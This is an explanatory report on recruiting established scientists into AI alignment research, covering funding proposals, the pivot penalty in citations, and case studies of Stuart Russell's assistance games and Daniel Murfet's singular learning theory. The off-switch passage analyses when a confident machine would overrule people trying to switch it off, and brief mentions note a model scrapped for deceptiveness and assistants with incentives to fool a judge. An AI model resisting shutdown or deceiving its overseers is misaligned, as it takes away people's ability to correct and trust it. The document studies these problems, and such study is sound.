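# Why some senior scientists recruited into AI alignment produced research and others did not

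## Recruiting established scientists into alignment, and how to judge the results

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. The problem arises from how modern AI systems are built. Developers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until the outputs score well on some test. They do not write the system's behaviour rule by rule, and a network can score well for reasons nobody wanted. For instance, a network scored by people's ratings may learn to give answers that please the raters instead of true ones. Some alignment researchers work on better training and supervision. Others work on interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings, and a smaller number look for mathematical guarantees about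 what a system will or will not do.

Since about 2015, established scientists from computer science, physics, mathematics and other fields have moved into AI alignment. Some produced research that others build on, some produced little, and some became public advocates. *Recruitment* means a senior scientist's move into alignment by invitation, by grant or on their own initiative. A *senior scientist* is a researcher, usually a professor, who had already established an independent record in another field or subfield.

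People in the field have wanted such recruits partly because they think the field is short of ideas. Geoffrey Irving (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, called for more independent ideas and expertise in alignment. That autumn the institute held a conference in London to bring newcomers together with experienced alignment researchers. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of the AI company DeepMind, hoped mathematicians would help in a more specific way. In an interview transcribed in *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), he suggested that developers might one day pause, analyse their systems in minute detail and perhaps prove theorems about them, to learn the systems' limits before going further.

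### The proposal to pay the best mathematicians

The most direct way to recruit would be to pay the most gifted living mathematicians whatever it takes. Members of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment, have suggested this since at least 2014, sometimes as a joke. They usually name Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 2006 won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

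Greg Colbourn (2023) turned the suggestion into a plan in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He proposed invitation-only fellowships paying $5 million for a year's work. Invitations might go to any Fields medallist, or to anyone a panel of leading alignment researchers would pick for a dream team. Contracts could be as short as three months, pay could in principle reach $1 billion, and a university that released a researcher might receive an endowment. Unlike a prize, the money would pay for effort regardless of results. Fellows would start with a two-week retreat, spending one week reading and one talking with alignment researchers, and those still keen at the end would get the longer offer.

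The plan rested on two beliefs. The first was that alignment was so young a field that newcomers had little to learn, so a fresh perspective mattered more than training. The second was that a lone genius could solve it. Colbourn argued that a new source of energy still has to spread across the world after someone invents it, whereas a proof about alignment might need only a small group to accept it and one AI system to embody it.

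The examples in the plan do not settle whether money would persuade such people to work on alignment. The Chinese technology company Huawei had hired four Fields medallists, but all four kept working close to their earlier research. The mathematician Abhinav Kumar had left academia for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund. Neither example shows a leading mathematician taking up a strange and ill-defined problem for pay, as the fellowship required.

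Colbourn acknowledged that past achievement is partly luck and may not carry over from one field to another. Recruits might produce clever work that misses the point but that everyone else feels obliged to take seriously, or they might develop a taste for wealth and build more powerful AI to get more of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had already objected that prize winners from elsewhere would not know where the real difficulties lie. Colbourn answered most of these objections by saying that somebody should run the experiment. A reader of the post objected that AI safety was more a social scene centred on the San Francisco Bay Area than a research community, and that many able scientists would not fit in.

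Nobody ran the experiment. Before publishing, Colbourn approached people and organisations privately and found no one willing to take the idea on. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a large donor to such causes, then collapsed in November 2022, which made it awkward to talk about spending on this scale. By the time Colbourn published the plan in March 2023, he thought a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI was more urgent. He later told a commenter that the main funders knew of the idea, but none was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat.

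In June 2022 a LessWrong user who signs as P. asked whether anyone had actually asked Tao to work on alignment. P. posted a draft email to him and gave readers until 23 June to object. One reader found the draft pushy because it gave Tao no reason to trust a stranger's judgement about what is urgent. Another pointed out that someone so prominent must receive more unsolicited mail than he can read. Several worried that clumsy approaches would use up goodwill that a better one would need, and recommended an introduction through people Tao already knew. P. then added a note that someone with much better chances would soon try to contact Tao, and gave priority to a second draft in the same post, addressed to Hassabis. A reader who later asked for news had found the plan to contact Tao but no report of what followed.

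Hassabis had already spoken to Tao. In the March 2022 episode of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, he said he wanted the scientific world's best minds "Avengers assembled" once AI systems came close to human abilities, and that he had told Tao this was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. The conversation seems to have been about a future team, and there is no public account of a job offer. By P.'s account of the same episode, Hassabis had not quite told Tao the full plan. Scott Alexander noted the approach that June in his newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, adding that there was no sign of interest from Tao. Scene Wiki's *Demis Hassabis* reproduces the item.

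Hassabis had earlier hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering its best developers in a single group, but rivalry among the people involved ended that plan, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of a 2026 book about him. In a later interview, summarised in *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still favoured a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, for the last few years before AI reaches human level. In both interviews he spoke of gathering people in the future, and listeners to the 2022 episode asked why anyone who thought the work so important would wait to begin it.

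Much less is recorded about what people did than about what they proposed. Hassabis talked to Tao at least once, and someone may have contacted Tao in the summer of 2022. In a comment that P. quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that his institute would gladly pay Tao, but that every adviser said people at that level will not work on problems that do not interest them. According to Yudkowsky, experience with university professors had already confirmed this, but his comment gives no names or numbers. No public account exists of anyone offering a mathematician of Tao's rank millions of dollars to work on alignment, so the claims that money can and cannot buy such work are equally untested.

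Tao's public interest in AI has meanwhile turned to mathematics rather than alignment. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that his subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 was how AI will affect mathematics and what mathematicians want their field to be for. People still suggest recruiting him to alignment. When a LessWrong post, *Terry Tao is hosting an AI to assist mathematical reasoning*, suggested using a workshop to interest him in the field, one commenter complained of hearing this several times a year with no reason given beyond Tao's fame for being clever.

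Two other people who might have inspired such hopes did move into alignment, both by taking jobs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted an offer from OpenAI in the same month as P.'s question, after readers of his blog had asked him what it would take. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman followed in July 2026. He is to join OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. Both were recruited by a company, rather than through the fellowship Colbourn had pictured with a great university's name on it.

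### Research yield and its measures

The *research yield* of a recruitment is what it added to alignment research: results that others build on, methods in use, and trained researchers who stay in the field. Advocacy is counted separately because it isn't evidence about whether senior scientists can do research in a field new to them, though a scientist who persuades a government to act may do more good than one who proves a theorem.

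Citation counts are the usual way to find out whether others build on a result, but they depend heavily on how crowded the topic is. Suppose that every paper on a topic cites ten earlier ones. If fifty papers appear in a year, the earlier work gains 500 citations, compared with 50,000 if five thousand appear. A middling paper on a subject that later becomes fashionable can thus overtake a much better one on a subject that stays small. Since work on large language models has grown enormously, a recruit who happened to choose them will look productive. Counts also miss many of the ideas that alignment researchers publish as forum posts, which citation databases cover poorly. Colbourn foresaw that academics might chase incremental results that collect decent citations but do little for the actual problem. It helps to look at how the citing papers use a result, because one that uses an earlier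 theorem or tool in its own argument is better evidence than ten that mention it in a list of related work.

Adoption by AI companies is an imperfect measure of whether a recruit's research improved safety. A method that a company applies to its models has at least proved workable on a real system, but companies also choose methods based on cost, speed, customers' tastes and what competitors do. Training on human ratings spread through the industry in large part because it made chatbots pleasant and useful, so its spread is weak evidence of how much safer it made them. A sound method may go unused because it slows a product down, and companies do not disclose everything they use. The measure favours recruits who work inside a company, because they can talk directly to the engineers who train the models. A pure theorist at a university may wait many years for the same chance.

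Recruitment can also be judged by the people a scientist trains. A professor who trains ten alignment researchers has arguably done more than one who writes ten papers, but it is hard to know what the ten would have done otherwise. Students who want to work on alignment seek out professors known for it, and some would have entered the field anyway. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is a former student of Aaronson's but entered alignment years before him. A commenter in P.'s discussion suggested Christiano as the natural person to show Aaronson what was worth working on. Counting former students now in the field would wrongly credit Aaronson's recruitment with producing Christiano. Such counts also favor professors who moved into alignment earlier. One who moved in 2016 has had time to see several students through a doctorate, while Tsimerman has had no time to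 do so.

### Five conditions and eight cases

Colbourn's fellowship took a position, sometimes without argument, on each of five conditions that might explain why some recruitments yield more than others.

- **Distance from earlier work.** The plan assumed that a week of core readings might be preparation enough for a brilliant person from any field, whereas a scientist whose old methods already bear on alignment may have a large head start.
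- **Students.** Fellows would arrive alone or with a few chosen collaborators, while a professor who redirects a whole laboratory brings many hands and leaves trained people behind.
- **Length of funding.** A year, or even three months, may suffice for a flash of insight but leaves little room for false starts.
- **Institutional home.** Fellows would work remotely with a pass to every major organisation, and so would lack the thing an employer supplies, which is daily colleagues, computing and a reason to continue.
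- **Career stage.** Prize winners tend to be older, and the plan conceded that they might adapt less easily to new ways of thinking, though they know more and have less need to build up a list of publications.

The main cases are eight scientists. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded a university centre for alignment research. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician from Melbourne, applied singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. The research organisation Timaeus also works on this theory. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, turned to interpretability. OpenAI recruited Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas; Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard; and Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods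 behind today's AI. Bengio founded a non-profit to design safer systems, and Hinton left Google and became a public advocate.

### Why the record is hard to read

Eight people is a small sample for judging five conditions. Even if each condition were a yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and eight people can cover at most a quarter of them, so one unusual person can make a condition look decisive.

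These scientists also chose to move, and companies and funders chose whom to ask, so their circumstances were not randomly assigned. Before OpenAI made its offer, Aaronson had known the arguments about AI risk for years and had said on his blog what might persuade him. Such prior interest could make a scientist more likely both to accept an offer and to produce research. In that case, an effect of the interest would be mistaken for an effect of the offer's terms.

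Failures are even harder to find. A professor who reads about alignment for a summer and then goes back to algebra publishes nothing on the subject, and nobody writes it up. The professors Yudkowsky's institute tried to persuade are anonymous, and there is no record of what came of the 2022 plan to contact Tao. These gaps create a selection effect, a pattern caused by who entered or stayed in the record rather than by the condition under study. For example, if most short grants led to no published work, the ones people remember would be those that worked, and short funding would look better than it was.

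The conditions also tend to occur together. A tenured professor who takes up alignment without leaving the university keeps a salary, a laboratory, students and colleagues. One who goes to a company on leave usually has a fixed term and leaves the students behind. If the first produces more, the cause could be the students, the time, the colleagues or some mixture, and comparing the two doesn't show which. A matched pair, two cases alike in most respects and different in one, can narrow the possibilities a little. But there are few such pairs among eight people, and none match in everything else.

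## How close the scientist's earlier work was to alignment

Colbourn's fellowship assumed that a brilliant outsider could catch up on alignment in about a week of reading. The largest study of scientists who change subject suggests that the move is harder than that. *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, by Hill, Yin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), examined 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and measured how far each was from its authors' recent work. This distance, the *pivot size*, is a number from 0 to 1. Papers with a larger pivot size were less likely to become highly cited, a fall in impact called the *pivot penalty*.

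### The pivot penalty

Pivot size depends on the journals in a paper's reference list. For each author, Hill and colleagues took the papers of the previous three years and worked out what share of their references went to each journal. They did the same for the new paper. If *a* and *b* are the two lists of shares, treated as vectors, then

pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It equals 1 when the shares match exactly and 0 when the lists have no journal in common.

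Suppose 80% of the references in a mathematician's recent papers are to an algebra journal and 20% are to a logic journal. In the next paper, 20% are to the logic journal and 80% are to a machine-learning journal. With the journals in the order algebra, logic, machine learning, the shares are *a* = (0.8, 0.2, 0) before and *b* = (0, 0.2, 0.8) after. Only the logic journal appears in both lists, so *a* · *b* = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each vector has length √(0.8² + 0.2²) = √0.68, so the product of the lengths is 0.68. The cosine is 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, and the pivot size is 1 minus the cosine, or about 0.94. A real researcher who had studied crime patterns and networks before writing about forecasts of COVID-19 scored 0.95. A vaccine researcher who moved from HIV and influenza to the coronavirus scored 0.51.

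Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots from the researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Average citations also fell as pivots grew, from about 30% above the average for the field and year to about 55% below it. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 93.5% of 153 fields. When researchers moved into a new field, using a division of science into 22 broad fields, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7, which corresponds to a roughly 40% lower chance of a hit.

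Citation data don't support accepting worse average results from large pivots in return for a rare breakthrough, which was the idea behind Colbourn's lone genius. Small-pivot papers were three to seven times as likely as large-pivot papers to pass the highest citation thresholds, and the gap was wider at higher thresholds. Counting only published papers also makes large pivots look more successful than they are. Of more than a million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

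Some of the gap arises because scientists who change subject differ from those who don't. To remove this effect, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, using work from 2005 to 2010. Across all authors in that sample, a pivot size of 1 was associated with a 7.5 percentage point lower chance of a hit than a pivot size of 0. Among papers by the same person, the difference was 4.1 points, so a little under half of the raw gap came from differences between people. Among papers by the same person in the same journal, the difference was 3.1 points.

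### When events force or invite a change

Even within one career, researchers choose when to change direction, and they may do so because their old line of work is yielding less. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which can push researchers to change direction for outside reasons. They compared about 165,000 researchers who had cited one of 13,455 retracted papers, but had not co-written it, with a similarly sized group who had cited other papers from the same journal and year.

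After a retraction, the affected researchers' pivot sizes rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both changes were larger, at 0.037 and 0.7 points, for those who had cited the retracted paper more than once and so had probably relied on it more. A much smaller test, on psychologists who had built on findings that later failed to replicate, had results in the same direction.

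So the penalty probably doesn't arise only because people change subjects when their work is going badly. But a retraction, besides pushing someone into a new subject, destroys results they were building on, and that loss alone could lower the impact of their later papers. A professor who leaves research that is going well to work on alignment doesn't lose those earlier results.

The COVID-19 pandemic is a closer parallel, because a new and urgent problem drew in researchers from almost every field. About 95,500 papers on it appeared in 2020. They were too recent to have gathered many citations, so Hill and colleagues rated each by how often its journal had published hits in the past. Larger pivots again went with lower impact overall, but impact fell with pivot size in only about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers from the same year. Chance may explain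 part of this difference, since some of the fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers. The difference would also be expected if newcomers were at less of a disadvantage on a brand-new problem, as Colbourn believed they were in alignment.

Researchers who took up COVID-19 worked in teams with on average 1.5 more co-authors than was normal in the field, and an unusual number of those co-authors were new to them. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact. But papers further from a researcher's earlier work still had lower impact in both large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and whether or not the paper acknowledged a grant. This penalty remained substantial after Hill and colleagues adjusted for all these factors together, along with the researchers' age and past impact. Collaborators may therefore improve a newcomer's chances without eliminating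 the penalty. The funding result is weaker evidence because an acknowledgement doesn't show a grant's size or duration.

### What single papers leave out

The study measures single papers, mostly by their citations, and leaves longer-run shifts to future work. It compares each paper only with the scientist's previous three years of work, so by the fourth year in a new field, a scientist's papers resemble the earlier ones and count as small pivots. The penalty for pivoting therefore applies to the first papers after a move. A recruit who writes two weak papers and then ten good ones would look, in these data, like someone who pivoted badly and later did well at something familiar.

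Using journals to measure pivots is a problem in computer science, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences. Publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, so someone who has attended the same conference for a decade can appear to be pivoting. Hill and colleagues suspect this is why three smaller branches of computing were among the ten fields where larger pivots went with higher impact. The larger branches showed the usual penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version also questioned the use of journals and thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with 154 fields in place of journals and still found the penalty.

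Newcomers' work may have low impact because it is worse or because insiders give it less credit, and the remedy depends on the cause. A commentary in the science magazine Undark (2025) argued that some of this penalty is a fair consequence of having to acquire expertise, since a cell biologist who turns to linguistics has a whole discipline to learn. Gatekeepers also seem to contribute. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants for doctoral places are penalized for changing discipline even before they have produced any research in the new one. Alignment was arguably quick to learn around 2016, when there was little to read, and takes longer now.

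### Stuart Russell and assistance games

Stuart Russell's earlier work was closer to alignment than that of the other seven scientists. In 1998 he proposed *inverse reinforcement learning*, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a numerical score for outcomes, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is given the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. A driver who slows down outside a school, for example, evidently cares about something besides arriving early.

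A method for inferring what people want was an obvious starting point once Russell began to worry about machines pursuing the wrong goals, but it needed two changes. A machine that simply copies a person's reward may try to get the person's lunch for itself, when it should help the person get lunch. And if the machine only watches, the person has no chance to teach it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which turns the problem into a two-player game between the person and the machine. Alan Fern and colleagues had described a similar set-up in 2014, and researchers now call both *assistance games*.

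*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the game as one in which a person and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state of the environment *s*, the person's action *a*ᴴ, the assistant's action *a*ᴿ, and a description θ of what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with probabilities over the possible values of θ and revises them as it watches the person act. Both try to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Because the reward depends on what the person really wants, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person into approving, but it may gain a lot by asking a clarifying question.

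The best-known result of this line of work is in *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, which examines whether a machine will let people switch it off. *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the paper's first version to 24 November 2016.

Suppose a machine can take an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. The machine can also announce the action and wait. A person who knows which case holds will allow the good action and switch the machine off before the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore does better by letting the person control the switch, and it doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*,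 the value of waiting falls to 6 − 9.2*e*, which is better than acting at once as long as the person errs less than about 35% of the time.

Yudkowsky and others have objected that this deference lasts only as long as the machine's uncertainty. If the machine in the example becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9*e*, so it should overrule anyone who errs more than about 4% of the time. That would be fine if the 95% were justified, but the designers may have left the person's real goal off the list of possibilities or given the machine a poor model of how people behave. The machine could then become confident in a wrong conclusion and stop deferring when people most needed to switch it off.

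Defenders of the approach reply that a machine with accurate beliefs about people's wishes has less need to defer, and that designers should start it with a range of possible goals so broad that some doubt always remains. Russell's recent remarks fit this reply. In October 2026 he spoke to The Information for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* after OpenAI had scrapped a model because tests showed that it was deceptive. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he said that machines that know exactly what people want are an unattainable goal. He had first used the term "alignment" for machines' goals in 2014 and now regretted it. Defenders have described what a well-built machine would do, but much of the objection still stands until someone shows how to write down a range of goals wide enough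 to include the true one.

For years, assistance games were also too hard to solve at any useful size. The assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal, which quickly becomes intractable, and it needs a realistic model of the person. Earlier experiments used small grids and fewer than twenty possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, acknowledged that most researchers had dismissed assistance games for complex tasks.

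Laidlaw and colleagues ran their own test in a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There were about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points. The researchers then separated the two tasks that the algorithm had to learn at once. One part of their network predicted the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure like those used in chess and Go programs then chose the assistant's actions.

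They combined the same kind of search with recordings of just five people in 18 building sessions to imitate a human builder. With this simulated builder, the new assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by copying an expert helper built about 3% and saved about four actions. Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Some players noticed that after they broke one misplaced block, the assistant removed others like it.

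This is a real advance on lemons and gemstones, but during training the computer could compare every block with the true plan, which is not possible in the real world. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. If a clever answer could fool the judge, the assistant would again have an incentive to deceive. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with full training on human ratings, because that training did not fit the game.

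Work on the theory continues. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies games in which the robot sees the person's move before making its own. These games are hard partly because what the robot can learn from a move depends on everything the person might have done in other circumstances. There is no public sign that any company trains its main models as assistance games. After ten years, Russell's line of work has produced one convincing demonstration, along with definitions and theorems that other researchers use, while the industry mostly trains on human ratings.

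### The Berkeley centre

Russell had money and colleagues as well as a head start. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on the risks of advanced AI. Explaining the grant in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* (2016), the funder said it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on those risks than Russell. It also believed that new academic centres had often helped philanthropists build new fields, and it expected this one to make it easier for other researchers to enter alignment.

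Seven professors joined Russell at the start. Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, and the other four were computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had committed most of it or soon would. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. He estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers.

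The funder made two more grants to the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years. The three grants total about $17.7 million, and one of them paid for the Minecraft study. According to Russell's *Progress Report* (2023), the centre is within Berkeley's main AI laboratory and also receives gifts from independent donors. It was still active in June 2026, when it invited about 250 people to its annual workshop (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

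Russell's funding makes it hard to tell how much the closeness of his earlier work contributed to his success. He moved a short way and produced results quickly, which fits the pivot penalty, but money and colleagues could explain his success equally well. The dates help a little, because the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning came out shortly before the centre opened, so he did not need the centre to find his first good idea.

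### Daniel Murfet and singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet's earlier work was much further from alignment in subject. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel Murfet*, lists his interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories. The papers on the page, dated 2015 to 2018, appeared in pure mathematics journals and have titles such as *The cut operation on matrix factorisations*.

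Murfet changed subject over several years. In 2018 he and James Clift wrote about derivatives of Turing machines, the idealised computers of mathematical logic, asking what it means to vary a program smoothly. In 2020 he and colleagues at Melbourne argued that singular learning theory was the right statistical theory for neural networks. In 2021 he, Clift and James Wallbridge applied the theory to the search for computer programs. The research organisation Timaeus started in late 2023. One version of its announcement credits Murfet with establishing the research agenda it had taken up, and another lists him as research director. He was still a mathematician at Melbourne at the time. In *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, he writes that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus.

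Singular learning theory is the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, who has developed it for more than two decades. Classical statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different model, so enough data will single out one setting. But in a neural network, many settings compute the same function. The best settings form a complicated shape that may cross itself or come to a point, at places called singularities. Algebraic geometry is the branch of mathematics that studies them.

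The central quantity of the theory is the *local learning coefficient*, written λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain a trained network's parameters. Some parameter settings near the trained one have a loss, or error score, within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set of settings shrinks roughly like ε raised to the power λ. If a model has two parameters and its loss is *u*² + *v*², the set is a disc. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the disc's area a hundred times smaller, so λ = 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², the data constrain only the sum of *u* and *v*, so the set is a long strip. The same reduction in ε makes the strip's area only ten times smaller, so λ = ½.

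Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, with Murfet as a co-author, explain why this could matter for alignment. Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour through its training data. Two networks can do equally well on those data while working differently inside, and they may then behave differently in new situations. The theory describes how learning from data chooses between such solutions. After *n* examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

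*n* × loss + λ × log *n*,

and the one with the lower cost is more probable.

Suppose the solution the developers want has a loss 0.01 lower than that of a cruder, misaligned one, but a λ 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, the intended solution's greater accuracy counts 10 units in its favour and its greater complexity counts 69 against it, so the crude solution is favoured. After 10,000 examples the figures are 100 and 92, and the intended solution is favoured. The switch happens a little past 9,000 examples. A network might therefore spend part of its training on a simple, misaligned solution even though the data favour the intended one in the long run. Strictly, the mathematics applies to Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning. Developers train real networks by a different procedure, which may not find the same solutions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede this, and base their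 case on experiments in which the theory has been a useful guide.

Those experiments began with small language models. Estimates of λ changed as the models moved between stages of learning, such as from predicting a word using only the one before it to recognising longer patterns. A refined version of the estimate could distinguish the roles of different attention heads, the components that move information between words. Murfet and colleagues then developed a second tool, *susceptibilities*. To calculate these, they vary the network's parameters slightly around their trained values and record how a quantity tied to one component varies with the error on a particular next word. Words with similar records may depend on the same internal mechanisms. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), which Murfet co-wrote, noted that earlier results of this kind came from "very small language models".

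*Patterning* (2026) applies the idea in reverse by retraining small language models so that chosen internal structures grow or shrink. It tracks both the intended effects and the side effects of each change. Its uses for alignment, such as steering a model away from gaming its instructions, are still proposals.

Researchers outside Murfet's circle have begun to test the tools. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles, report that others had already applied λ and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But nobody had checked such measurements in a pretrained language model against a mechanism found by independent means. Ji and colleagues studied how a model with a billion parameters closes nested brackets correctly. They altered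 or removed components and watched how the predictions changed to find the ones responsible. Then they measured the geometry around all 144 components at 154 points in training.

The two descriptions partly agreed. When a component became more or less important to the task, one geometric measure of how sensitive the predictions were to its parameters tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51 (1 would be perfect agreement). Most of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so the measure was less good at picking out particular components than other geometric measures were.

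Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ in a model of this size. The method samples parameter values near the trained ones. With standard settings, the samples moved each parameter by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the trained network. When they kept the samples close enough to prevent this, the estimate merely reflected the assumptions they had put into it. They built a different sampler to solve this. Their finding casts doubt on what some of the measurements in large models had captured, though the results from small models need not have the same fault.

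If the measure is research produced, the criticism counts in Murfet's favour, because Ji and colleagues took the theory seriously enough to look for its faults and repair one of its main tools. Two of the leading machine-learning conferences also accepted papers on susceptibilities in 2026. But nobody has yet shown that the theory makes AI systems safer.

### Distance of subject or portability of method

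Murfet's tools hardly changed when he moved from matrix factorisations to language models. Judged by journals alone, the move would look nearly as large as possible, because papers on the two subjects share almost no references. But Watanabe had already shown that the singularities of algebraic geometry govern how certain models learn, and Murfet knew that geometry better than most people in machine learning. His work on Turing machines carried over as well. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) cites the 2018 and 2021 papers alongside the recent ones on language models. Pivot size measures which literature a scientist reads, so it can miss a method that works in two literatures.

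Russell's method also applied to alignment. The two men's earlier work differed in how close it was to alignment, yet both produced research that others use, so closeness cannot be a requirement. Because both arrived with a usable method, comparing them cannot show what happens to someone who arrives without one. Simplex, a small group that applies a theory of prediction from physics to neural networks, is another example of an existing method that proved usable. The informative comparison would be with professors who found no connection between their methods and alignment, but their cases are unrecorded.

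Portability is also easy to see in hindsight, because once a method has worked, calling it "portable" means little more than calling it "successful". The idea is useful to a funder only if portability can be judged before the scientist moves. One fair test is whether the scientist can name a specific tool and a specific question about AI systems that it might answer, preferably with published work already connecting them. Russell would have passed in 2015 because of inverse reinforcement learning, and Murfet in 2020 because of Watanabe's work. Max Tegmark's physics gave him a general style of working more than a particular theorem to apply. Tsimerman's prize-winning work helped to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a statement about geometry and number theory, as BetaKit explains, and it has no published link to alignment so far. If he does important work in alignment anyway, the case for portability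 will be weaker.

The distance between Murfet's earlier work and alignment did seem to delay him. Russell published his first two papers on assistance games in the year his centre opened. Murfet took about two years to move from Turing machines to neural networks. An organisation formed around the agenda three years after that, and the work on language models reached the main conferences another two or three years later. A one-year fellowship that began in 2018 would have ended before he published anything on neural networks.

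## Whether the scientist brought students and a laboratory

Unlike Colbourn's fellows, a professor with a laboratory can put many people to work on alignment. But those people also have to change subject, and most will be partway through other work.

### How a laboratory changes subject

In physics and machine learning, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the daily work, and whoever did the most on a paper is usually its first author. The professor raises money, chooses students and suggests problems. A professor's new interest therefore takes a while to become research. The professor has to find money the laboratory may spend on the new subject and learn enough to recognise a good problem. Students then pick problems and learn the tools, which can take a year or more if they start from nothing. Conferences take some months to review the papers they write. Years later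 the students graduate and carry the work to companies, institutes or their own laboratories.

Suppose a laboratory has five doctoral students, one in each year of a five-year doctorate. If the existing students keep their topics and every new student works on alignment, one of the five works on alignment in the first year, three in the third and all five in the fifth. The first alignment student graduates at the end of the fifth year. A funder who paid for two years would see two students partway through their training.

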